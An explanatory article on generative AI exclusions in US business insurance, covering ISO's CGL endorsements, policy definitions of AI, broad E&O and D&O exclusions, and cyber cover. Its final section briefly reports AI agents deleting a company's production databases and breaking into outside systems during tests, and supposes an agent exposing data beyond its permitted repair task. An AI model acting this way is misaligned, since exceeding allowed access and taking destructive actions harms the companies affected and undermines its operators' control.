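# Generative AI exclusions in commercial insurance policies

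## What does a business liability policy cover, and how is a risk excluded from it?

Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general liability policies to exclude losses arising from generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code. In *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*, Recamara (2026) reported in October that brokers were urging businesses to check whether their policies still cover AI risks.

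The clauses change the commercial general liability (CGL) policy, the basic insurance a US business carries against lawsuits. If an outsider sues over an injury, damaged property or certain other harms such as defamation, the insurer pays for the legal defence and, up to a limit, whatever the business owes. It does not pay for a fire in the business's own warehouse, which falls under property insurance. According to *The CG 00 01 Form Decoded* (2020), a training presentation by the insurer Argo Group, a CGL policy is the first cover most businesses buy, and many would struggle to stay open without it.

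### The parts of a CGL policy

The most widely used version of the policy is form CG 00 01, from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for insurers. The form has three coverage parts, each with its own promise to pay.

Coverage A applies to bodily injury and property damage, as when a customer slips on a freshly mopped shop floor, breaks a wrist and sues for the hospital bill and lost wages. An "occurrence", which the form defines as an accident, must have caused the harm. The harm must happen during the policy period, and the business must not have known of it before the period began. Property damage means physical injury to tangible property, or the loss of its use. Coverage A does not apply if a client only loses money, with nobody hurt and no tangible property damaged or unusable.

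Coverage B covers personal and advertising injury, but only from a closed list of offences: false arrest, malicious prosecution, wrongful eviction, libel and slander (including disparaging someone's goods), publishing material that violates a person's privacy, and, in the business's own advertisement, using another's advertising idea or infringing a copyright, trade dress or slogan. If a bakery's leaflet falsely claims that the bakery across the street uses spoiled flour, and the rival sues, Coverage B applies. It does not cover a copyright claim unrelated to an advertisement.

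Coverage C pays modest medical bills for people hurt on or next to the business's premises or by its operations. It exists partly to settle small accidents before they become lawsuits.

Coverage A includes a category called products and completed operations, which is for harm from goods already sold or work already finished. For example, a joint in a pipe that a plumber fitted might fail three months later and ruin the kitchen below. The category has its own payment limit, and ISO also publishes it as a separate coverage part that insurers can sell alone. For that reason, one of ISO's three generative AI exclusions applies only to products and completed operations.

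Most firms of any size carry other policies around this one:

- An umbrella policy sits above the CGL policy and pays when a large claim has used up the limit beneath it. Some umbrellas are also a little broader than the policies below.
- Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, known in Britain as professional indemnity, covers claims that professional work or a service was faulty, including claims for purely financial loss.
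- Directors and officers (D&O) insurance covers claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it or what they disclosed to investors.
- Cyber insurance covers hacking, data breaches and similar failures, usually both the firm's own costs and the claims of people whose data leaked.

Losses involving AI can fall under several of these policies. The law firm Jones Day, which advises policyholders, gives some likely examples in *“A-Eye” on Coverage*. A crash involving an autonomous vehicle fits the CGL policy or a product liability policy, while an investor lawsuit over a company's inflated AI claims may fall under D&O or cyber insurance. If an AI hiring tool discriminates, the claim may fall under D&O insurance or employment practices insurance, which covers claims by workers and job applicants. An exclusion in the CGL policy therefore affects coverage for only some AI losses.

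### Limits and the duty to defend

Each part opens with a promise called the insuring agreement. In Coverage A, the insurer promises to pay the damages that the business becomes legally obligated to pay, and to defend the business against any suit seeking those damages.

Limits cap what the insurer pays for damages. In the sample policy that Argo Group uses, the insurer pays at most $1 million for any one occurrence and $2 million in a year for general claims, with a separate $2 million for products and completed operations. The limit for one occurrence stays the same however many people sue, so three customers hurt by a collapsing shelf would share $1 million. Two accidents that each used the full $1 million would exhaust the year's general limit.

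The insurer's promise to defend the policyholder is separate from its promise to pay damages, and is often more valuable. Justice Mosk, writing for the California Supreme Court in 2001, explained that under the standard policy the insurer must defend a suit that alleges harm within the coverage, and must pay damages for harm that the claimant proves to be within it. If the rival bakery's claim is baseless and the court dismisses it after two years, the insurer owes no damages but has paid the lawyers for those two years. Those fees do not normally reduce the policy limit, since the limits section of the form does not mention defence costs. The duty to defend ends once judgments, settlements and medical payments have used up the limit.

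Under the same paragraph of the form, the insurer has no duty to defend a suit over injury to which the insurance "does not apply", and exclusions define when it does not apply. So a business that loses cover for a kind of claim can lose the insurer's payment for its legal defense as well as for damages. For a small firm facing a weak lawsuit, legal fees may be most of the cost.

### How an exclusion works

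The standard form already has a long list of exclusions, which Argo Group divides by reason. Some exclude losses that belong in another policy, such as car accidents, injuries to employees, pollution, and damage to electronic data. Others exclude losses that insurers generally regard as uninsurable or as the ordinary risk of doing business, such as war, harm the business intended, and the cost of replacing its own defective product. The exclusion for car accidents does little harm, because auto insurance is easy to buy and nearly every business with a van has it. An exclusion does more harm when there is no other policy, or when the business did not know it needed one.

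The order of reading matters too. A loss has to fall within the insuring agreement before any exclusion becomes relevant, which is the point of Insurance Journal's *The MOST Basic CGL Coverage Concept* (2016). Exclusions and their exceptions can look as if they grant cover when the loss was never in the policy to begin with. Take an accountant whose AI tool miscalculates a client's tax bill. Nobody is hurt, nothing tangible is damaged, and bad arithmetic is not a Coverage B offence. The CGL policy did not cover that claim before 2026, so a generative AI exclusion takes nothing away from it. (The accountant's E&O policy is another matter.)

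An insurer can add an exclusion that the standard form lacks by attaching an endorsement, a document that changes the policy's terms. Endorsements can also widen cover. ISO's CG 21 47, on employment-related practices, is a typical restrictive endorsement. It adds an exclusion to Coverage A for bodily injury to a person arising out of a refusal to hire, a dismissal, or treatment such as harassment or discrimination, and a matching exclusion to Coverage B. The generative AI exclusions are endorsements of this kind, so a policyholder who reads only the main form will not find them. The last four digits of a form number give the month and year of the edition, so CG 40 47 01 26, the broadest of the AI exclusions, dates from January 2026.

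### Who writes the wording, and who decides to use it

ISO began in 1971 as a non-profit association of insurers and is now part of Verisk, a listed data company. A federal appeals court, in *In re Insurance Antitrust Litigation*, counted more than 1,400 insurers in the association and noted that one of them, Hartford, complained in 1984 that the CGL form left insurers open to claims years after a policy had expired. Insurers no longer make ISO's decisions. In *Testimony of Mr. Kevin Thompson* (2006), an ISO executive told the US Senate that in 1994 ISO had removed itself from insurers' control and ended their say over which forms it would draft. This is the company's own account, given in defence of an antitrust exemption. Insurers can still ask ISO for new forms, and *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association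 Big "I", reports that the AI endorsements came about because insurers requested tools for dealing with the risk.

After ISO drafts a form, it submits the text to state regulators, because the states do most of the insurance regulation in the US. Verisk's annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K*, gives a figure of about 2,000 regulatory filings a year. ISO filed the generative AI endorsements in many states, with a proposed effective date of January 1, 2026 (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). The same package included new exclusions for assault or battery and for human trafficking.

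States handle filings differently. Many require an insurer to obtain approval before it sells a product, according to Claims Journal's *Demystifying Specialty, Wholesale, Surplus Lines and Specialty-Admitted Insurance* (2019). An insurer can file to adopt an ISO form itself or authorise ISO to file on its behalf, a service Verisk advertises in *ISO’s Policy Forms* (2019).

ISO's by-laws prevent it from requiring an insurer to adopt any of its forms, and insurers may use the text in whole or in part, as Thompson testified. An insurer with permission to use an AI exclusion also chooses which policies to attach it to. It might add the endorsement to a marketing agency's policy but not to a bowling alley's. A form filing therefore shows that an insurer wants the option, but the number of filings doesn't measure how many policies contain the exclusion. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest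 in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, said she had seen more insurers filing to use the endorsements, but that actual use might stay unclear until policies came up for renewal.

Shared wording lets buyers compare policies, and after courts have interpreted a phrase a few times, insurers and policyholders know roughly what it means. Courts have not yet interpreted the wording of a new endorsement, so its meaning is less certain.

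### How much of the market uses ISO wording

Published figures for the share of US policies built on ISO wording differ. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, a law firm's note to construction companies, gives approximately 82% of property and casualty policies. InterWest's *Insurers Start Excluding AI Risk in Some Policies*, from an insurance agency, gives roughly 86%. Neither cites a source.

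Verisk counts all of the 100 largest US property and casualty insurers among its clients, for the lines of insurance it serves, but it does not report what share of policies use ISO's forms. A client may buy loss statistics and write its own contracts. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, writes that most CGL insurers build on ISO's forms, and the public evidence probably doesn't support a more precise claim.

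Policies that "build on" ISO forms can still vary a good deal. In *Reevaluating Standardized Insurance Policies*, Schwarcz compared homeowners policies, which people commonly assumed to be uniform, and found radical differences between insurers on important terms. Most departures from the standard gave the customer less cover. The finding does not carry over directly to CGL policies, which are a different product, but it is a reason not to assume that a policy containing ISO language matches the ISO form. Whichever percentage is right, it is the share of policies that could easily take the new exclusions, not the share that have them.

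### Admitted and surplus lines insurers

The filing process applies mainly to admitted insurers, which are licensed by the state where they sell. The state regulates their policy forms, and if an admitted insurer fails, a guaranty fund financed by the others pays at least part of its customers' claims.

Surplus lines insurers cover risks that admitted insurers will not, often new ones with little loss history. They are generally free of rate and policy form regulation, according to a handbook from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. Their customers have no guaranty fund protection. Surplus lines premium was $131 billion in 2024, or 12% of all US property and casualty insurance, according to NAIC's *Surplus Lines* (2025). Syndicates at Lloyd's of London wrote 16% of that premium, around $21 billion, which is one way London policy wordings reach American businesses.

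A surplus lines insurer can draft an AI exclusion and begin using it without waiting for ISO or, in general, for a regulator. Big "I" noted that some surplus lines insurers were already using AI exclusions before the ISO forms took effect. Public filings are therefore a poor guide to this part of the market, and a business with a surplus lines policy has even more reason to read it.

### Silent AI cover

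Before these clauses appeared, most policies did not mention AI. Suppose a restaurant's chatbot tells a customer that a dish contains no peanuts, and the customer has a severe allergic reaction. The customer has suffered a bodily injury, apparently by accident, and the standard form has no exclusion for software that answers questions, so Coverage A appears to apply. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". Lyons explains that insurers absorbed AI losses under traditional policies because those policies did not exclude them. The term is modelled on "silent cyber", which dates from the years when insurers found that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses they had not priced into the premiums.

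Silent cover is a problem for the insurer because it may be covering a risk it never charged for. It based the restaurant's premium on years of claims about wet floors and food poisoning. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO exclusions, told Insurance Journal that an insurer takes on an exposure in exchange for the premium it collects. With silent cover, the exposure can grow without any increase in the premium.

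The policyholder also faces uncertainty when a policy doesn't mention AI. It has an argument for cover, perhaps a strong one, but will learn how the insurer interprets the policy only after a claim arrives. Jones Day argues that traditional policies should cover many AI losses, but warns that losses covered today may not be covered at the next renewal. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported on a less confident study, which warned that silent wording could leave claims in dispute across cyber, E&O and third-party risks. When a loss falls near the boundary between two policies, each insurer has some reason to argue that the other should pay.

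An insurer can remove doubt about whether a policy covers AI risks by expressly covering them, usually for an extra charge, or by excluding them. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers more often exclude them.

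## What do the standard generative AI exclusions say?

ISO's three generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance are very short. The Coverage B version, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), fits on one page. Each form adds a sentence or two to the policy's list of exclusions and then gives the same definition of generative AI. The forms differ in how much cover they remove.

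CG 40 47 removes the most coverage. PropertyCasualty360 reprints the full text, which adds an exclusion to Coverage A for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI, and a matching exclusion to Coverage B for personal and advertising injury. The form doesn't mention Coverage C, which pays modest medical expenses, but it removes that coverage too, because Coverage C excludes whatever Coverage A excludes. If the restaurant with the peanut-allergy claim had CG 40 47 on its policy, the insurer could refuse to cover either the lawsuit or the small medical bill.

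CG 40 48 adds only the Coverage B exclusion. With this form on its policy, the restaurant is still covered for the allergic reaction, but not for the chatbot falsely telling diners that the café next door failed a hygiene inspection. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* links insurers' interest in Coverage B to deepfakes and intellectual property claims. Its example is a lawsuit accusing the study platform Quizlet of using a publisher's exam guides. This is a weak example, because study material is not an advertisement and the claim would probably fall outside Coverage B even without an AI exclusion.

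CG 35 08 amends only the separate products and completed operations policy. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* describes the form as aimed at completed operations, which readers could take to include finished work insured under an ordinary CGL policy. That work comes under Coverage A, so the exclusion that applies to it is CG 40 47. A plumber whose ordinary policy has only CG 40 48 attached is still insured if AI played a part in a pipe joint that fails three months after the job.

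None of the three exclusions applies only to Coverage A of a CGL policy. An insurer willing to cover AI-written advertising but not AI-related injuries would have to draft its own clause.

According to Big "I", CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 can be used with both versions of the CGL policy. The occurrence version covers injury during the policy period, and the claims-made version covers claims made during it. The difference matters in the year an insurer adds the exclusion. Suppose someone is hurt in 2026, and the business renews with CG 40 47 in January 2027 and is sued that March. If the business has occurrence policies, the 2026 policy applies, without the exclusion, but if it has claims-made policies, the 2027 policy applies, with the exclusion.

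### "Arising out of" or "attributable to"?

Published descriptions of CG 40 47 differ on its wording. *What construction companies should know*, an alert from the large insurance broker Gallagher, describes an exclusion for injury "arising out of, or attributable to" generative AI. The text that PropertyCasualty360 reprints has only "arising out of". Jones Day (2026), Lyons, and Verisk's own summary of the three forms, published in Insurance Journal, also use that phrase alone. Gallagher seems to have added "attributable to" as an explanation.

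The extra words may not change much, depending on how loose a connection courts accept under "arising out of". But a policy that contains "attributable to" doesn't have the ISO form, so the rest of its wording may differ too.

ISO puts quotation marks around terms that a policy defines. In the AI exclusions, "bodily injury" and "generative artificial intelligence" have them, but "arising out of" does not, so the policy leaves it undefined. The definition of generative AI also uses words it does not explain, such as "content" and "responses". Courts normally give undefined words their ordinary or dictionary meaning.

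### The definition, phrase by phrase

All three forms define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model" that is "trained on data" and has "the ability to create content or responses". The definition gives text, images, audio, video and code as examples, but the list is not exhaustive because it begins with "including but not limited to". Verisk told Big "I" that it based the definition on existing ones from government sources and the NAIC.

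"Machine-based learning" presumably means machine learning. That leaves out software that follows rules a programmer wrote, such as a spreadsheet formula or a website assistant that matches a customer's question to one of 40 prepared answers. "System or model" is broader than "model" alone. A model is the trained network, while a system could include the search tools, instructions and other software around it, so an insurer need not show that the fault lay in the model.

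The phrase "trained on data" adds little to the definition, because almost every learning system learns from data. It does confirm that a program written entirely by hand is outside the definition, however sophisticated its output looks.

Most disputes will probably be about the last phrase. "Ability" refers to what a system can do, even if it was doing something else at the time of the accident. A general-purpose language model that a firm uses only to sort invoices still meets the definition, because it can write an essay.

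"Responses" is harder to interpret. It could mean answers to a person's questions, which would add little to "content", or any output that follows an input, which would cover nearly all machine learning, including systems that nobody in the field would call generative. An insurer could argue that the broader meaning is right because "responses" must add something to "content". A policyholder could reply that the defined term is *generative* artificial intelligence, and that every example on the list is something a person can read, see, hear or run.

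The narrower meaning seems more natural, and it fits the distinction Big "I" draws between ordinary AI, which processes data and makes decisions, and generative AI, which creates something new. Cohen Seglias, however, warns construction companies that the exclusion may be broad enough to bar claims involving any aspect of AI. The text supports that warning only if a court reads "responses" broadly.

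### Testing the definition on five systems

A customer-service chatbot built on a language model is easy to classify as generative AI because it learned from data, writes text, and gives responses in any sense of the word.

A coding agent, which writes and runs software with little supervision, also meets the definition, because code is on the list. Some insurers' own definitions expressly name autonomous agents, according to Big "I", and ISO's does not. The omission probably makes no difference, because the exclusion applies to injury arising out of the *system* and doesn't require the harm to come from a piece of content. If a warehouse conveyor crushes a visitor's hand, the insurer can rely on the exclusion whether the agent wrote faulty control software for the conveyor or operated it directly. If the agent deletes a client's database, the exclusion hardly matters, because Coverage A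 would not normally have paid for lost data anyway.

A traditional spam filter learns from data but produces only a score or a label. Suppose a landlord's filter hides a tenant's email about a smell of gas, and the building later explodes. The filter is not generative AI under the narrower reading of "responses", so the landlord keeps the cover. But many filters now use language models, and such a filter has the ability to create text even if it only ever outputs "spam" or "not spam".

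The same difficulty arises in factories. To explain why insurers find AI hard to price, Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run before anyone notices, producing thousands of identical claims. Yet the ISO exclusion may well not apply to a conventional inspection camera, which sorts items into "pass" and "reject". If the manufacturer replaces it with a newer model that can also describe each defect in a sentence, the exclusion probably does apply, and the manufacturer could lose cover for the same inspection mistake.

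In office software, such as a word processor with a built-in writing assistant, the "system" could be either the assistant or the whole program. It is more natural to treat only the assistant as the system, since nobody trained the rest of the word processor on data. If the whole program is the system, most documents a company produces come from generative AI, but even then an injury can hardly arise out of a feature that the writer never used.

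A harder case is a safety manual in which an AI assistant rephrased one sentence and changed the maximum pressure for a valve. If someone is injured as a result, the injury does arise out of AI. But the insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and two years later nobody may remember which sentences the assistant changed.

### What the forms leave out

The exclusions don't specify whose AI they apply to. By contrast, the car accident exclusion in the standard CGL form applies to vehicles that an insured business owns, operates, rents or borrows. Gallagher warns that the AI exclusion may apply when a business uses AI only indirectly, through vendors, consultants or project systems. Analysts at Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurance filings, said in a webinar that the definitions insurers are filing don't separate a company's own AI tools from outside services, according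 to a summary by Big "I". A builder who has never used a chatbot could therefore lose cover because a supplier used one to write the installation instructions for a bracket.

The same ISO package supports a counterargument. Its new assault and human trafficking exclusions both use the phrase "committed by anyone", and both list failures by the business itself, such as negligent hiring, training and supervision. The AI exclusions contain neither the phrase nor such a list. A policyholder could argue that ISO's drafters would have written "by anyone" in the AI exclusions if they had meant it. The insurer would likely reply that an assault needs someone to commit it, whereas an exclusion for a kind of system needs no such person. The insurer probably has the stronger argument, but a policyholder's lawyer could still use the difference in wording.

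The forms also set no minimum for how much the AI must have contributed. Rosanes describes a contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job and then finds that the exclusion covers a later claim on the project. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, the insurance marketplace whose research Rosanes was reporting, said more carefully that the exclusion could apply if the AI work contributes to the claim. Even on a broad reading of "arising out of", using AI somewhere on a project isn't enough for the exclusion to apply. A wrong price in an estimate doesn't injure anyone, but a wrong quantity of reinforcing steel might if the crew builds to it.

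The wording makes no exception for AI output that a person has reviewed. In Gallagher's example, an AI-assisted shop drawing or calculation contains an error, project staff check and approve it, and a structure fails. The insurer may still argue that the loss arose out of generative AI. The contractor can dispute causation by arguing that the real cause was the engineer who signed off the drawing.

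Finally, the forms have no exceptions, although other exclusions in the standard policy often do. The pollution exclusion, for example, does not apply to injury from the smoke of an accidental fire. ISO could have written a similar exception for spelling correction, translation, or AI features that a supplier switched on without telling the customer. Without one, a business that makes trivial use of AI has to argue that the AI did not cause the injury.

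### Two claims under the three forms

In the first example, a roofing company uses an AI tool to write an advertisement. The advertisement falsely states that a local competitor has lost its licence, and the company publishes it without checking. The competitor sues for libel. Coverage B would ordinarily pay for the defence and any damages, provided the roofing company did not know the statement was false.

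In the second, a contractor uses an AI tool to help calculate the load on a roof beam. The tool leaves out the weight of snow. An engineer looks over the figures and approves them, the contractor builds the roof, and two winters later it collapses and injures three people. They sue the contractor, and Coverage A would ordinarily respond. (If the contractor's policy also excludes professional engineering services, as some do, the claim may fail for that reason before anyone mentions AI.)

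| Form attached | AI-written advertisement defames a competitor | AI-assisted calculation contributes to a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47, on a CGL policy | Excluded under Coverage B | Probably excluded under Coverage A, if the AI's part in the collapse is enough |
| CG 40 48, on a CGL policy | Excluded under Coverage B | Not excluded |
| CG 35 08, on a separate products and completed operations policy | No effect, since that policy never covered defamation | Probably excluded, because the collapse came after the work was finished |

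The advertisement claim is simpler because the AI wrote the words that did the harm. The tool's error, the engineer's approval, and perhaps a weak weld or exceptional snowfall all contributed to the collapse. The contractor would argue that the engineer's mistake broke the causal link to the AI, while the insurer would argue that the beam was too small because of the AI's figure.

Timing also affects the collapse claim. If the roof had fallen during construction, a separate products and completed operations policy would not have applied, so CG 35 08 would have been irrelevant. The contractor would have claimed under the CGL policy, and payment would have depended on whether that policy carried CG 40 47.

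### The other three forms

Rosanes writes that ISO published six standard forms in July 2025, but names only the three above. The others are probably endorsements for umbrella policies. Two logs of ISO notices in PropertyCasualty360 (2025) show a general liability filing announced on July 17 and a filing of umbrella forms on July 28, both with the same proposed start date.

Verisk's *2025 Year in Review* also reports generative AI endorsement filings in several lines of business, and lists an umbrella endorsement update next to the general liability one. It gives no form numbers, so the identification is likely but not certain.

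An exclusion can be expensive even if only the umbrella policy has it. Suppose the three people hurt in the roof collapse win $3 million, and the contractor has a CGL policy with a $1 million limit and no AI exclusion. The CGL insurer pays $1 million. If the umbrella policy above it excludes generative AI, the contractor owes the other $2 million.

ISO is also introducing a separate, larger revision of its umbrella forms, the June 2026 edition. Sugrim (2025) lists 28 jurisdictions for it, and in some, the changes apply only to policies from April 2027. Umbrella wording may therefore vary from state to state for some time.

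Verisk also planned to offer generative AI exclusions in 2026 for farm policies and businessowners policies, the packages of property and liability insurance that many small firms buy instead of a separate CGL policy. It expected to submit the businessowners filing in the second half of the year. Its outline of planned changes to commercial auto insurance mentions assault and human trafficking but not generative AI.

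### Verisk's account of the purpose

Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that exclusions allow insurers to accept customers they might otherwise refuse. Without them, he said, underwriters, who decide whether to insure a customer and at what price, "might just walk away from the risk".

The argument makes sense for some businesses. An underwriter might know what to charge a marketing agency for accidents in its office but have no idea how often its AI-written advertisements will defame someone. With CG 40 48, the underwriter can cover the accidents and exclude claims over those advertisements. Without such a form, the underwriter would have to guess at a price or turn the agency away.

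It is less persuasive as a general account. Nothing in the forms limits their use to customers the insurer would have refused. An insurer can also attach CG 40 47 to the policy of a bakery it has covered for 20 years, which leaves the bakery with less insurance. Lam gave no examples of customers who had obtained cover because of the exclusions. Competition may restrain insurers somewhat. Alana McMullin, the insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make a policy less attractive to buyers.

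PropertyCasualty360 gives a different explanation. It reports that ISO's general liability policies were not written with injuries from generative AI in mind, and that the endorsements "clarify this intent". An insurer could therefore argue that a policy without an AI exclusion was never meant to cover losses from generative AI. But the same analysis concludes that attaching any of the forms will generally reduce coverage, because nothing specifically excluded these losses before. If so, a policy without the endorsement presumably still covers them.

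## Which other business policies now exclude AI?

Many AI claims fall under E&O or D&O insurance instead of general liability. Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that she expected the first court disputes over AI exclusions to involve these policies. Some of their AI exclusions are much broader than ISO's.

### Berkley's absolute exclusion

W.R. Berkley, a US commercial insurer, introduced the best-known AI exclusion in 2025. It is meant for D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability policies, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Fiduciary liability insurance protects the people who run a company's pension or other benefit plan against claims of mismanagement. The exclusion lists four categories, and the insurer can refuse a claim that arises out of any of them.

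The first part of Berkley's exclusion covers the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity", whereas ISO's forms don't specify whose AI counts. Suppose an architect designs foundations from a soil report, and the surveyor used a chatbot to write the report's conclusions. If the building sinks and the owner sues, the insurer can refuse to cover the architect, even though nobody at the architect's practice used AI.

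Berkley's exclusion lists six examples, including content made with AI and the policyholder's failure to detect AI content that somebody else made. *Old Policies for New Technology*, a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes how criminals used a deepfake of the chief financial officer of the engineering firm Arup to obtain $25 million in transfers. If shareholders sued a company's directors for letting such a fraud succeed, Berkley's exclusion would apply, even though someone else had used the AI to defraud the company.

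The list also includes missing or inadequate AI policies and training, breach of any legal duty concerning AI, and any product or service incorporating AI that the policyholder sells or uses. It ends with promises made by a chatbot. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which Ropes & Gray also discuss, a tribunal made the airline honour a discount that its chatbot had invented.

The second part of the clause excludes claims over what the policyholder says about AI. This includes statements about the company's use of AI, its plans to use it, and the threats it faces from AI, including from competitors. For example, a tutoring company might tell investors that chatbots pose little danger to its sales. If sales then collapse and the investors sue over that statement, the exclusion applies even if the company has never used AI. This may be the most expensive part of the clause for directors, because investor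 lawsuits are a main reason for buying D&O insurance.

The third part of the exclusion applies to any violation of a law that regulates AI or disclosures about it. The fourth applies to any demand or legal requirement that the company investigate, monitor or respond to the risks of AI.

*AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a set of slides for the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, includes an absolute exclusion in the same form as Berkley's. The slides do not name Berkley, but the text even keeps the reference to "federal, state, provincial" law. The one difference is the layout, which lists the third and fourth limbs as examples under the second, so a literal reader could take them to cover only *statements* about breaking an AI law. This has little effect, since the first limb already excludes breaches of legal duties concerning AI. Hopkins,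 a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, presented the clause alongside other approaches, so the slides are not evidence that any Lloyd's insurer uses it.

### How broad is "artificial intelligence"?

Berkley's definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The wording is mostly taken from the EU AI Act but omits the Act's reference to "varying levels of autonomy". A broad definition does limited harm in the Act because the Act places its heaviest duties on only some AI systems, but under an exclusion the policyholder can lose cover because of any system that meets the definition.

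A factory camera that only sorts items into "pass" and "reject" may fall outside ISO's narrower definition, but it almost certainly falls within Berkley's, because sorting is a prediction or a decision.

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* (2025) raises a practical objection by asking whether the term covers client portals and document completion software, and whether the policyholder, or even the insurer, could tell which of a company's systems fit. Software that copies a customer's name into a template should fall outside the definition because it infers nothing, but it would fall within the definition if the supplier added a feature that suggests the next clause, and the customer might not notice the change.

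### Exclusions for "use by the insured"

*AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (2026), by Haynes Boone, a law firm that represents policyholders, quotes a narrower exclusion that applies to the use of *generative* AI "by the insured". The wording comes from an actual policy, but the firm does not name the insurer. It closely resembles language that Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog, attributes to Hamilton Insurance Group. Hamilton's definition of generative AI gives ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples. The list is probably old, since Google dropped the name Bard in early 2024, but the definition also covers newer models.

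This wording is narrower than Berkley's in whose AI and what kind of AI it applies to, but it requires a looser connection between the AI and the claim, which need only be "in any way involving" the AI. Suppose an accountant makes an arithmetic mistake in a tax return and has a chatbot polish the covering email. The AI did not cause the client's loss, but an insurer could argue that the claim involves its use. Under Berkley's wording, the insurer would have the harder task of showing that the claim was based upon, arose out of or was attributable to AI.

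The table compares the two wordings, assuming that the policy would otherwise cover each claim.

| Claim | Berkley's absolute exclusion | Generative AI use "by the insured" |
|---|---|---|
| A law firm's chatbot invents citations, and the client sues the firm | Excluded | Excluded |
| An architect relies on a surveyor's AI-written report | Excluded | Probably not excluded, since the architect used no AI |
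| Directors fail to spot a deepfake, and shareholders sue | Excluded | Probably not excluded, since the fraudster used the AI |
| A company's chatbot promises a refund that the company doesn't offer | Excluded | Excluded if the chatbot is generative |
| Investors sue over a false claim that a product uses generative AI | Excluded | Open to argument, since the company may have used none |
| Investors sue because a company played down competition from AI | Excluded | Probably not excluded |
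| A consultant's scoring model misjudges a client's borrowers | Excluded | Not excluded if the model only produces scores |

Exclusions this broad were still uncommon in E&O insurance in the spring of 2026. Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* reported in May that most E&O policies did not mention AI, but that brokers had seen sweeping exclusions on policies for law firms, architects and medical facilities. Hamilton had used them since 2024. Lawyers are an obvious early target because their mistakes appear in public court records. In April, a lawyer at the global firm Sullivan & Cromwell had come under scrutiny for a filing with more than 40 AI errors and false citations.

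A law firm whose policy excludes AI may have to bear AI-related losses itself. Testudo, which sells AI liability insurance, told Insurance Insider US that suppliers of legal AI pass liability to the firms that use their tools. An underwriter said exclusions had not yet appeared in financial services, where insurers were still asking clients how much AI output reached customers.

Technology companies buy their own kind of E&O insurance, which covers faulty software and services. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports that some insurers decline to cover errors in AI output under these policies, while others add endorsements that name the AI losses they will pay for. These endorsements can also reduce cover if the insurer treats the list as complete.

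### Cyber insurance and losses without a hacker

Cyber insurers have mostly kept covering AI. *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* (Maschke, Nelson and Simek) notes that some have added endorsements confirming this coverage, because they see deepfakes and AI-written phishing as faster versions of frauds they already insure. The harder problem is an AI agent that causes a loss while using access its owner gave it.

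Cyber policies pay when a defined event occurs, often a "security failure" or "unauthorized access". Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) gives the example of a company that lets an AI agent into its network to find and repair weaknesses. The agent exploits one of them, moves through connected systems and exposes sensitive data. The insurer could argue that this was not unauthorized access, because no outsider broke in and the agent had permission to be on the network. The company could reply that the agent's permission to repair systems did not cover exposing their data, or that the exposure alone is enough to trigger the policy. The result would depend on the policy's definitions, which vary considerably between insurers.

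In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted production databases at PocketOS, a software company, according to *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026). A policy that covers any accidental system failure might pay for the resulting business interruption, but one that requires an attack might not.

In the better-known incidents of 2026, AI agents entered other companies' systems during tests. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluator METR described in August. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered real companies' systems after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. "Unauthorized access" describes what happened to the affected companies well, but a policy that requires a human attacker or malicious intent fits less well. The developers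 would have needed cover for any damage their agents did to others. No known insurance dispute followed, because the incidents caused no reported damage, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal.

Reuters found that MSIG, QBE and Beazley, three large insurers, were reviewing their cyber wordings in response. Ryan Kratz of MSIG USA said insurers would need to keep reviewing policy language as AI becomes able to carry out attacks on its own. Serene Davis of QBE said that if an AI-related event leads to a "conventional cyber incident", the losses stay within the cyber policy. That would reassure a company whose attacker used AI, but it doesn't settle whether a company is covered when its own authorised AI agent deletes a database. Beazley told Reuters it was developing new coverage, and in September it launched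 a "clarifying endorsement" on AI-related cyber attacks, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026).

Greg Eskins of the insurance broker Marsh also told Reuters that underwriters saw the importance of a product that responds to such events. But Jenny Soubra of Verisk described exclusions that parts of the industry were discussing. One would apply when a single AI model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations at once. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event. For example, a purchasing agent might order ten years' supply of packaging because the price was low. A cyber insurer could reasonably refuse that claim, but the company may find that no other policy covers it, since E&O insurance pays for claims by others, not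 for the company's own bad purchases.

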